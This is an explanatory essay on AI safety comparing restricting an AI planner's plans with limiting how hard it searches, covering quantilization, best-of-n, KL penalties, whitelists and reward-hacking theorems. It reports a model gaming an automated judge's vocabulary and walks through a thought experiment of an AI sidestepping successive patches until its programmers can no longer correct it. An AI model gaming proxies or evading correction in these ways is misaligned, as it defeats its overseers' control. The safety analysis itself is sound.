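# Restricting an AI's plans or limiting its search: which better guards against options nobody foresaw

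## The problem and the two ways of limiting a planner

A planner is a computer system that generates candidate plans, scores them, and selects one to carry out. Chess programs do this with moves, navigation software with routes, and AI agents built on language models with sequences of commands and messages. A strong search will sometimes find plans that the system's designers never thought of. Some of those plans are the reason for building the system. Others score well but do harm, and designers cannot specifically forbid plans they have not imagined. Researchers in AI safety have proposed two kinds of precaution. One restricts the plans available to the system, and the other limits how hard the system searches among them.

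### Generating, scoring and selecting

Database software contains a modest planner that shows all three steps. To answer a query, the software must read and combine several tables, which it can do in many orders. Every order returns the same answer, but some take far longer. *Neuro-Symbolic Query Optimization in Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes how the planner moves through these equivalent plans and compares them. It may check every plan, discard large groups of plans early, or start from a random plan and refine it. The number of possible orders grows exponentially, so, according to *Analytical Queries* (2023), planners often consider only plans of a certain shape. Engineers already restrict plans and cut searches short, though for speed.

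The planner cannot run every plan to see how long it takes, so it relies on estimated costs. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Re-optimization* (2019) reports experiments with PostgreSQL, a widely used database, in which the planner's search included a good plan but the planner estimated a much lower cost for a bad one. Searching more plans would hardly have helped with such poor estimates.

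This kind of estimated cost is a proxy objective, a score that the system optimizes but that only approximates what its designers want. In a database, a poor estimate can only slow the answer, because all the candidate plans return the same result. When an AI agent is told to raise a company's sales, its candidate plans can have different results, since one might improve the product and another might defraud the customers.

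Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy objective in a way the designers did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines it as optimization that shifts a system towards outputs with a high proxy score while the true objective suffers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) allows for a milder case, in which the score rises but the work does not improve. In Wahi's example, an automated judge rated a language model's explanations in a production system. A change to the model's instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

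Wang and colleagues explain why a harder search makes this worse by appealing to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. At first, a high proxy score goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the system towards unusual outputs, of which the evaluator saw few examples in training, and high scores no longer indicate quality. Wahi notes that a harder search does no damage if the proxy overstates the value of every plan by the same amount, because it still ranks the plans correctly. The problem arises when the errors lie among the plans that the search favours.

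### Options nobody foresaw

Designers could look for such errors if they could list everything the system might do. They cannot if the system is what the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls cognitively uncontainable, meaning that we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. Whether a system is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board. But even without understanding chess, the novice knows that the program will not upset the board, because it can only output moves. The program is therefore easy to contain in the larger world.

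The classic reason designers fail to foresee an option is that the system is more intelligent than they are. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well as it did by making those moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that an observer can still predict where an agent's actions will lead without predicting the actions themselves. (Arbital was a wiki that hosted much early writing on AI alignment.) This is awkward when a planner has a proxy objective, because the designers can be fairly sure that the score will be high but have little idea how the system will achieve it.

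A system can also surprise people without being smarter than they are, if it searches a part of the space that humans find hard to handle. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI programs fit this description. Conversely, a small enough domain can contain even a perfect player. In tic-tac-toe, for example, people who know the basic strategies can always force a draw. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the program is confined to the game, with no way to turn its own transistors into a radio and recruit a bystander to attack its opponent.

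Strong uncontainability is a stricter condition, in which an agent can win by strategies we would not recognize as successful even if someone showed them to us beforehand. Yudkowsky imagines an observer from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. The observer could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. A sketch of an air conditioner would make no sense to them, because they don't know the facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that explain why it works, and more time to think would not supply those facts.

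This distinction matters when people review plans. A reviewer can judge a plan from a merely uncontainable planner even if they would never have thought of it themselves. But if the planner is strongly uncontainable, the reviewer may read the whole plan and mistake the decisive step for something odd but harmless.

How often strong uncontainability arises is open to dispute. One reason to expect it is that people understand some domains badly. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and many of the ways people have found to exploit it came as a surprise. Another reason is historical. People in the 11th century could not have anticipated the 21st, although their brains were the same as ours, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws of nature. But we know some other domains very well. Chemists understand molecules well enough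 to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. This suggests that an agent may be strongly uncontainable in one domain and quite predictable in another.

### The minimality principle

The proposal to limit a planner on purpose owes much to a view about the first very powerful AI, which Yudkowsky sets out in *Minimality principle*, a wiki entry last edited in 2017. He assumes that each small addition to such a system's power adds danger, and concludes that its builders should use it for the least dangerous plan that would stop later AIs from destroying the world soon afterwards. He measures a plan's danger by the thinking it demands of the AI, not by how risky its physical actions look.

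His example of dangerous thinking is a search for ways to reach a goal using strategies from every possible domain. He would limit each routine search to one domain. Searches across all domains would be rare and visible to the programmers, who would have to permit them, and operators would check the results. This combines the two precautions, because it narrows the plans open to most searches and makes wide searches less frequent.

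Yudkowsky counts mild optimization among the ideas that descend from this principle. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, rather than trying to get the highest possible score. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the standard example of a system that paints one car pink on request and does not go on to fill the universe with pink cars.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* summarizes the approach as advice not to run the dangerous search at all, rather than running it and trying to ensure a good result. It also notes that limiting a general system is difficult because the system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so engineers cannot simply make one weaker. Abilities in particular domains can come from the same general machinery, which makes it hard to remove only the dangerous ones.

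### The two levers

Wahi distinguishes what a method can represent from what a particular optimizer discovers, and the two ways of limiting a planner differ in the same way. Restricting plans changes the plan space, the set of plans a system can consider and carry out. Limiting search changes which of those plans the system is likely to choose but, at least in principle, not the set itself. Several methods of limiting search need a base distribution, which is a distribution over plans that designers trust to be fairly safe, such as the plans a human would produce.

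| Lever | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting plans | Blacklist | Forbids listed plans and allows the rest |
| | Whitelist | Allows listed plans and forbids the rest |
| | Limited tools and outputs | Gives the system only certain tools, permissions and channels |
| | Short planning horizon | Leaves out of account whatever lies beyond a set number of steps or span of time |
| Limiting search | Satisficing | Accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold |
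| | Quantilization | Picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected score |
| | Small best-of-n | Draws a few candidates (n of them) from a base distribution and takes the one with the highest score |
| | KL penalty | Charges the system's score for moving its behaviour away from a base distribution |
| | Capped computing time | Stops the search when a fixed budget runs out and takes the best plan found so far |

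Blacklists are the most familiar restriction. Their well-known weakness is that a planner can turn to the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the allowed plan most similar to a forbidden one. Limits on tools work more like whitelists. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that a coding agent might have read-only access to the internet, except for a short whitelist of sites it can write to. Human programmers could not work that way because their jobs are too varied, but a specialized agent perhaps could.

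On the search side, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer that uses human actions as its base distribution is a compromise between a human and a maximizer, with a proven bound on its expected cost. The KL penalty is the common choice in training language models. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the system maximizes its expected score minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalizes departures from the base more heavily.

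Every computer has finite speed and memory, so in one sense all computing time is capped. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* builds a theory of rational behaviour from this limit and looks for the best program that a given machine can run. A system can use a small amount of computing time extremely well, and a cap alone does not make it aim for less than the best result it can find.

Some methods could be classed as either restricting plans or limiting search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists a limited planning horizon and a limited amount of optimization as forms of limited optimization. Here, a limited horizon counts as a restriction because it excludes long plans, however promising they are. Best-of-n counts as a limit on search, but it also resembles a restriction because it can only return plans that the base distribution could produce. This gives little protection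 with language models. Wahi points out that they normally give every allowed sequence of text some positive probability, so the number of draws is what matters. If a harmful plan turns up once in a million draws, sixteen draws will include it about once in 62,500 attempts, while a million draws will include it 63% of the time.

KL penalties raise the same issue. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, states that the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies each output's base probability by the exponential of its score divided by β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A plan with zero base probability therefore stays at zero, but any other plan can become likely if its score is high enough. When β is 1, a plan that starts out a thousand times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its score is about 6.9 points higher. So whether a KL penalty keeps out a strange plan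 depends partly on how badly the proxy overrates it.

Two other proposals, penalizing large side effects and giving the system goals that need only bounded effort, fit only partly in the table. Both change what the system is trying to achieve, and Arbital classes them as hybrids of limitation and alignment.

### Measuring the pressure

Comparing the methods requires a measure of optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search selects for high-scoring plans. The smaller the share of candidates a search would accept, the more pressure it applies. Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* expresses this in bits, calculated by inverting the share of possibilities at least as good as the one achieved and taking the base-two logarithm. A search that accepts one plan in two applies 1 bit of pressure, one that accepts one in 1,024 applies 10 bits, and one that accepts one in a million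 applies about 20. Each extra bit halves the share of plans the search would accept.

The calculation is easy for a quantilizer because q is exactly the share it accepts. The top tenth is 3.3 bits and the top hundredth is 6.6. The calculation is less exact for best-of-n, because the best of 1,024 draws falls on average in roughly the top thousandth of the base distribution but sometimes falls well short. Wahi cites a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, on how far best-of-n can move behaviour from the base. For 1,024 draws the bound is about 8.6 bits, compared with 10 for a quantilizer that accepts one plan in 1,024.

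These figures are meaningful only relative to a particular distribution of plans. A plan that is one in a million among random strings of commands may be one in three among the plans of a competent engineer. *Measuring Optimization Power* concedes that nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems. A more serious limitation is that bits measure how strongly plans are selected, not where the proxy is wrong. Wahi argues that distance from the base distribution cannot by itself rank methods by their vulnerability. A small shift may concentrate probability on an exploit that was already fairly likely, while a large one may favor plans that the proxy scores accurately.

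### What a limit has to achieve

Choosing between the two kinds of limit depends on two questions. The first is how much capability each gives up, meaning performance on the tasks for which people wanted the system. Informed opinion differs widely, even on closely related proposals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that confining AI systems to well-scoped tasks and set resources arguably gives up little of value, because most of the work we want from them needs expertise more than autonomy. In the discussion beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, by contrast, a critic of Yudkowsky objects that a system that had to get its medium- and long-term decisions from humans would be at an enormous disadvantage and little safer. On milder search, MIRI accepts that agents that avoid extraordinary strategies will lose some of the benefits of superhuman AI along with some of the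 risks.

The second question is whether a strong search can reach the unforeseen options. This is harder to test than the first question, because even if the system avoids every bad plan on the designers' list during a trial, they still don't know what it would do with plans nobody thought to list.

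## Arguments and theorems about restricting plans

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky, gives the best-known argument against relying on lists of forbidden plans. Suppose designers penalize a planner's highest-ranked plan and others like it. The next best plan will often be a similar one that the penalty misses, because similar plans share the features that made the original score well.

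### The happiness example

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy, where happiness is a score computed from the states of human brains. He assumes its programmers can see what the AI plans before it acts and can edit its goal without the AI resisting or deceiving them.

At first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. This encourages the programmers, who improve it and add computing power. As the AI learns more about the world, it can consider more plans, and one of the new ones is to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI gives people heroin. The AI becomes slightly smarter, and the same thing happens again.

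| Plan that now scores highest | What the programmers penalize in response |
|---|---|
| Administer heroin | The AI administering heroin to humans |
| Administer cocaine | The AI administering any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| Research a new happiness drug that is on no list | The AI forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Any machine forcibly administering heroin |
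| Pay humans to administer heroin | Anyone administering happiness-producing drugs without consent, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | Nothing, because the programmers can no longer edit the AI against its will |

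The last plan avoids every earlier penalty because nobody administers or takes a drug. Before that plan appears, the AI has gone back to taking out the garbage and all seems well. Each patch works on the plans the AI can consider at the time, so a test run just after a patch would find nothing wrong. The failure comes later, when the AI can consider more plans. Yudkowsky therefore worries about developers who have an incentive to remove the problems visible today, since their fixes may stop working once the AI becomes much more capable.

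He concedes that the story could end without disaster if the AI kept checking every new kind of plan with its users and letting them correct it, but he would not want to rely on that. The story is a thought experiment, so it describes one way patches could fail but gives no estimate of how often they would.

### When the argument applies

One of Yudkowsky's three preconditions is that the search is driven by consequences. A system that chooses a plan for its outcome has the same reason to choose any other plan with that outcome. A system that repeated a fixed routine would not look for a substitute when someone removed a step. Yudkowsky extends the condition to any other search that, when one plan is blocked, may find a similar plan that meets the same criterion.

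The domain must also be rich, meaning that a forbidden plan has so many close variants that designers can't be sure they have described them all. A ban on heroin, for example, leaves an unknown number of other chemicals and tricks with much the same effect. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. If designers ban a program from playing in the center, they can check that none of the other eight squares does almost the same job, since the center lies on four winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining square on two. The ban therefore does what they intended.

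The remaining precondition is that the designers cannot fully specify what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers need not keep adding patches to define good positions. Patching could still fail in a chess program with a faulty idea of good play. If an early program kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board, a rule against that might lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead.

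Yudkowsky expects most real goals to meet this last condition, and illustrates why with the word "poisonous". The boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely irregular, even though people treat "poisonous" as one simple idea. Similarly, "make people happy, but not in some weird and worthless way" sounds like a short instruction only because the listener already knows which ways are worthless. An AI that fully understood that category would need only the one instruction. For an AI that didn't, Arbital argues, examples labeled by people would probably leave much of the category uncovered.

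This part of the argument looks weaker for language models than for the hand-written penalties in the story. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing captures what people mean by "poisonous" much better than any list a programmer could type. But it will still have some errors, and a planner that searches for high scores may find them.

### Christiano's objection

In the comments beneath the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts most of this reasoning but draws a different conclusion. He regards any design that maximizes an explicit goal and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties as "totally doomed", for this and many other reasons, so he expects reasonable people to work on other designs. He argues that if nobody can define a goal explicitly, the system must not maximize an explicit definition of it. He also suspects that many AI researchers who dismiss the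 problem mean that advanced systems will not pursue explicitly represented goals at all.

Yudkowsky replies by suggesting that the more precise point of disagreement may be whether advanced agents will be consequentialists, or will maximize anything over a rich space. He thinks they will. He expects Christiano to answer that approval agents, which choose actions according to how an overseer would rate them, are not like that, but he bets that they would turn out to be once someone described their architecture in more detail.

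Christiano's objection is a reason to doubt that engineers will build the happiness AI, but it does less to remove the underlying problem. An overseer's rating is also a proxy objective if the overseer can be wrong. If developers forbid one action that the overseer overrates, a system that searches hard for highly rated actions can still choose similar ones that are also overrated. Whether this matters in practice depends on how hard the system searches, which the comments don't settle.

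### Blacklists and whitelists

Yudkowsky advises restricting AIs to a whitelist of conservative categories of strategies and goals, rather than allowing every conceivable plan that isn't on a blacklist. As the happiness AI becomes smarter, a blacklist lets through more plans that nobody thought of. A whitelist limited to filing, jokes and garbage would have blocked all the drug schemes, but also a new treatment for depression.

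The LessWrong post *worrying about the vase whitelisting* expresses fair confidence that whitelisting helps with safety in the short to medium term, but doubt that it stays robust as systems become more capable. One reader took this to mean that whitelisting suits housecleaning robots but stops helping at some level of capability between theirs and superintelligence. It could stop helping in at least three ways.

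Permitted steps may combine into a plan nobody foresaw. People usually whitelist steps because there are too many complete plans to list. A system with 50 approved commands can form about 98 quadrillion different ten-command plans, and whoever approved the commands has examined almost none of these plans. Reading customer records and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the records.

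*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in agents built by running a language model in a loop. A model that must stop after a fixed number of steps always produces an output, which a judging program can check. But the looping agent may never stop, and the judge's approval of single outputs doesn't guarantee anything about the agent as a whole. To prevent the endless loop, the paper proposes a counter or some other built-in mechanism that forces the agent into a final state.

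Melo and colleagues also show when a guarantee survives combination. Designers must start with parts proved to have the property and join them only by operations proved to preserve it. Putting steps in sequence preserves the property of stopping, because a finite chain of steps that each finish also finishes. But harmless steps can form a harmful sequence, as in the case of the leaked records.

A whitelist can also fail because an approved category is loosely defined. "Serve food that is not poisonous" has the same irregular boundary as "do not poison anyone", and "relieve the patient's distress" might cover heavy sedation. If such a case scores well, the planner may choose it, and the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem returns inside the permitted category. Designers can narrow the category to plans well within what they know to be safe, but this also excludes more good plans.

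Finally, the physical system may be able to do things that its formal list of actions omits. A tic-tac-toe program's list contains only the empty squares on the board, but the computer running it also uses power and gives off electromagnetic signals. Yudkowsky's worry about transistors that work as a radio concerns these physical effects. The idea has some precedent, since an evolved circuit once picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own.

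### Approving what one does not understand

All of this assumes that a person can at least judge the items on the list. Strong uncontainability undermines that assumption. Someone who approves an item checks that none of the effects they know about is harmful, but they cannot check for effects that depend on facts they lack.

A reviewer who doesn't understand the physics behind a plan can approve dangerous options and reject useful ones. Suppose the 11th-century observer from Yudkowsky's example must review a list of building materials and methods. Pipes, pumps and sealed vessels of gas would all look harmless. By approving them, the observer might unknowingly permit an air conditioner, along with dangerous devices that depend on the same physics. If the list included the complete air conditioner, the observer might reject it as useless.

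One response is to limit the list to domains that people understand very well, and to narrow the system's contact with everything else. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reviews proposals of this kind. At one extreme, engineers could seal the system in a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals, but they would lose the benefits of having built it. A system that only answers open-ended questions is more useful, but it can manipulate the people who read its answers. Restricting the answers to yes or no makes manipulation harder and leaves the reviewer with only two possible outputs to consider, though the consequences of acting on an answer may still be hard to foresee.

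### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A restriction on plans would matter less if the proxy objective ranked all the permitted plans well enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves how far this depends on which plans the system may use. The paper treats plans as policies, which are rules that give the system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of allowed policies in opposite orders. If the proxy is unhackable, switching to an allowed policy with a higher proxy score cannot lower the true reward.

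In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It gives some better and worse results the same score, but it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

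A restriction can repair the attic-only proxy. If the robot's battery lasts for one room at most, a clean attic scores highest on the proxy and the owner values no available result more, so no reversal remains. However, the robot can now earn its owner at most 1 point instead of 3.

Adding policies can just as easily make an unhackable proxy hackable. This happens with the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom if the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This policy averages half a point on both the proxy and true value. Cleaning only the kitchen scores nothing on the proxy but has a true value of 1 point. The coin toss scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen, so the proxy is now hackable.

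Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the allowed policies contain an open set, meaning they include some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. If the true reward differs between any of the allowed policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank them all exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

The proof is easiest to follow when the system can also choose its policy by lottery. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. They then share a best policy and a worst one. Suppose some other policy has the same proxy value as a lottery with a 40% chance of the best policy and a 60% chance of the worst, but the same true reward as a lottery with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. A lottery with even chances would then beat that policy on the proxy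 and lose to it on the true reward, which contradicts the starting assumption. The chance of the best policy in the matching lottery must therefore be the same for the proxy and the true reward, whichever policy is chosen, so the two rankings are identical.

This theorem still applies under some natural restrictions. Designers might allow only policies whose score is within a small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, but both sets still contain small adjustments in every direction.

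The result changes if only finitely many policies are allowed. In that case, there is always a proxy that is unhackable and distinguishes between policies, yet differs from the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which fails if the policies all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. For instance, two policies always lie on one line, and a proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

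The theorem seems to offer some support for restriction, because a whitelist of complete policies would be a finite set. But it establishes only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designers' own proxy is suitable, and there may be little room for error. Skalse and colleagues analyze an environment with four policies that involve no randomness. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings of these policies. For each of those 12, a proxy that simplifies the ranking by treating policies as equal can do so for only one particular pair. Treating any three as equal makes all four equal.

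A finite list also helps less when the planner's error lies in its predictions. A world model is the planner's representation of what its actions will lead to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality, even though the reward is correct. The paper gives a counterexample showing that, even with a finite set of policies, there may be no imperfect model free of such reversals. However, it offers some support for short plans by deriving a planning horizon within which the system is safe from exploitation, under a relaxed definition with a set tolerance.

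The theorems of Skalse and colleagues depend on a very strict definition, as they acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no search would ever find that pair. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, whose proxy gives no credit for solving climate change. The omission hardly matters, because the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning. A hackable proxy may therefore never be hacked, although only an unhackable one guarantees this.

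Other papers use weaker standards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a proxy unhackable relative to a set of only two policies, one of which serves as a reference. This guarantees much less than a proof covering everything a system might do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy optimized for the proxy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a base policy. By this definition, a robot that cleans only the attic is hacking if the base policy cleans two rooms, but not if the base policy cleans one. This is closer to the practical question of whether the designers would have done better without the optimization.

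Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimization, unless designers give up optimizing rewards. Their theorems support restriction as a possible remedy but do not show that it works better than a milder search.

### Whether a program can check for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. Such a checker would make it much easier to draw up a whitelist. Their proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

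Suppose the harm checker existed. Take any program, and write a second program that runs the first in isolation and does something harmful only if the first one stops. By checking whether the second program does harm, we would learn whether the first one stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing the machine in every case.

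The theorem concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that approximate checkers may be possible, but write that even in the best case their error rate would be arbitrarily small, never zero. In the 2016 preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues also point out that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident, for all practical purposes, that no catastrophe will follow. They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

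*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers need to check only the particular programs they intend to run, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, and researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, in which case the assumption about superintelligent machines would not hold.

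Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for highly restricted classes of programs and has been useful in train scheduling. But they think a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that these methods could not verify such a machine. The theorem does not prove this claim about how much capability a restriction would remove. CSER answers that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so solving them need not require a machine that runs arbitrary programs. CSER is more convincing about what the theorem implies, though it accepts that complex programs may still have consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

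Melo and colleagues describe a restricted system that could carry a guarantee. The underlying model must always stop, and a judging program examines each output. If the judge rejects one, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge has already accepted. This takes extra computing time and may make the system less accurate. They note that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

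Verification therefore helps with only some of the ways a whitelist can fail. Engineers may be able to prove that a program never sends a command outside its approved list. That proof would cover stray radio signals only if it also modeled the hardware. It would show that the approved commands are harmless in combination only if someone had first defined harm in a form a program can check.

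## Arguments and theorems about searching less hard

Skalse and colleagues wrote that the alternative to limiting the policies is to control the optimization. The simplest way to do this is to tell a system when a plan is good enough.

### Satisficing

Suppose the designers of Arbital's car-painting system give it a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car earns nothing, but capping the score this way does not limit the system's effort, because the system can never be certain that it has succeeded. Its expected score is the probability that at least one car is pink, and it can always try to raise that probability. A plan with a 99.99% chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 99.9% chance, so the system might add another coat of paint, then guard the car, then paint spare cars in case something happens to the first. If for every plan there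 is another that uses slightly more energy and succeeds slightly more often, the system has a reason to use all the energy it can get.

A satisficer instead accepts any plan whose expected score meets a threshold. If the threshold is a 95% chance of producing a pink car, it can paint the car and stop. It could also choose an extreme plan with a 99.999999% chance, since that meets the threshold too. Which plan it carries out depends on the order in which it considers them, which the definition doesn't specify. A system that starts with short, ordinary plans will probably stop at one of those. But programmers often find it just as easy to return the highest-ranked candidate as to return any good one, and a satisficer that returns the highest-ranked candidate behaves like a maximizer.

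A satisficer might also build a maximizer to reach its threshold. MIRI calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, since maximizing can be an extremely effective way to pass a threshold. Designers could forbid the system to build maximizers, but that ban is a blacklist, and many close variants of a maximizer could fall outside it. The line is hard to draw because even a thermostat pushes a room towards one temperature, and there is a long series of devices between a thermostat and a powerful AI.

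A satisficer becomes more predictable if it draws plans at random from a base distribution and takes the first that meets its score threshold. If 20% of the plans in the base distribution pass, no plan becomes more than five times as likely as before. If only one in a million passes, some plans become a million times as likely. Designers can't tell from the threshold alone how large this increase will be. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer removes this uncertainty by fixing the share of plans that qualify instead of the score they must reach.

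### The quantilizer

Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution. A q-quantilizer ranks the plans by expected proxy score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these plans at random, each with probability D(a)/q, counting only the part of the last plan's probability that fits within q. When q is 1, it copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring plan that the base distribution could produce.

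Suppose an agent has to raise a company's sales, and the base distribution contains four plans. The proxy measures sales. One of the plans, misleading customers about the price, raises sales the most but also does 20 points of harm that the proxy doesn't measure.

| Plan | Proxy score | Base probability | Probability when q = 0.5 | Probability when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead customers about the price | 10 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
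| Redesign the product | 8 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Email existing customers | 5 | 35% | 70% | 0% |
| Change nothing | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| *Average proxy score* | | 4.05 | 6.1 | 9 |
| *Average hidden cost* | | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| *Average true value* | | 3.05 | 4.1 | −1 |

A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a and D(a) is the plan's probability under the base distribution. Plans wholly inside the top fraction q have a probability of exactly D(a)/q, and plans outside it have a probability of zero. The plan at the edge gets at most D(a)/q, because no more than its full base probability can fall inside the fraction.

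The expected hidden cost is the sum, over all plans, of each plan's probability times its hidden cost. A q-quantilizer multiplies no plan's probability by more than 1/q, so if no hidden cost is negative, the sum also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the sales example, the expected hidden cost reaches this limit because all the harm comes from the highest-scoring plan.

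Unlike with a blacklist, the designers do not need to know which plans are harmful, or even to have thought of them. They need only be confident that plans drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good one without inspecting any.

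The random choice is essential. A system that always took the plan at the 95th percentile would also avoid the most extreme scores, but it would put all its probability on one plan. If that plan had a base probability of one in 1,000, it would become 1,000 times as likely, and the assumptions don't rule out that the plan is harmful.

### Why quantilization is optimal, and when

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score of any strategy with the same guarantee. Suppose designers want an expected hidden cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. Then no plan may be more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because all the hidden cost might lie in that plan. A 0.1-quantilizer gets the highest expected score within this limit. It makes the highest-scoring plans 10 times as likely,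 in order of score, until the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof treats the hidden costs as if an opponent had placed them after seeing the strategy. This is sensible if designers know nothing about where the proxy goes wrong, but if they know something, they may be able to do better. For example, a quantilizer does not discard the very highest scores, though they seem the most suspicious. Under Taylor's assumptions there is no reason to discard them, because the errors could lie anywhere. If designers have evidence that the proxy's errors grow quickly towards the top, discarding the highest scores can be the better strategy.

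The theorem gives no guarantee for plans outside the base distribution. If the base distribution never produces a plan, that plan adds nothing to the average harm under that distribution, however bad it is, so a strategy that sometimes uses it could do unlimited damage. Carey points out that this affects several published ways of mixing imitation with optimization. When plans vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact plan has zero probability under the base distribution. An algorithm that adds a bonus for imitation to the score and then picks the highest-scoring plan therefore has no bound on the harm it can do, even though it appears to stay close to the demonstrations.

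### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can return only a plan it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given plan at least once in n attempts is at most n times its base probability. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution. Best-of-10 has the same worst-case factor of 10 as a 0.1-quantilizer.

Taylor's optimality result implies that best-of-10 cannot beat the 0.1-quantilizer on expected proxy score. In the sales example, best-of-10 averages about 8.2 points, compared with 9 for the quantilizer. Best-of-10 also misleads customers about 40% of the time instead of 50%, because its 10 draws sometimes don't include the misleading plan. More generally, if no two plans tie, the best of 10 draws falls on average at about the 91st percentile of the base distribution, while the 0.1-quantilizer averages the 95th.

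The two methods differ so little that the choice may depend on convenience. Best-of-n needs only a source of plans and a score, which anyone with a language model already has. In practice, n also serves as a safety setting, because raising it from 10 to 1,000 to get better answers also raises the upper limit on hidden harm a hundredfold.

### Hidden benefits

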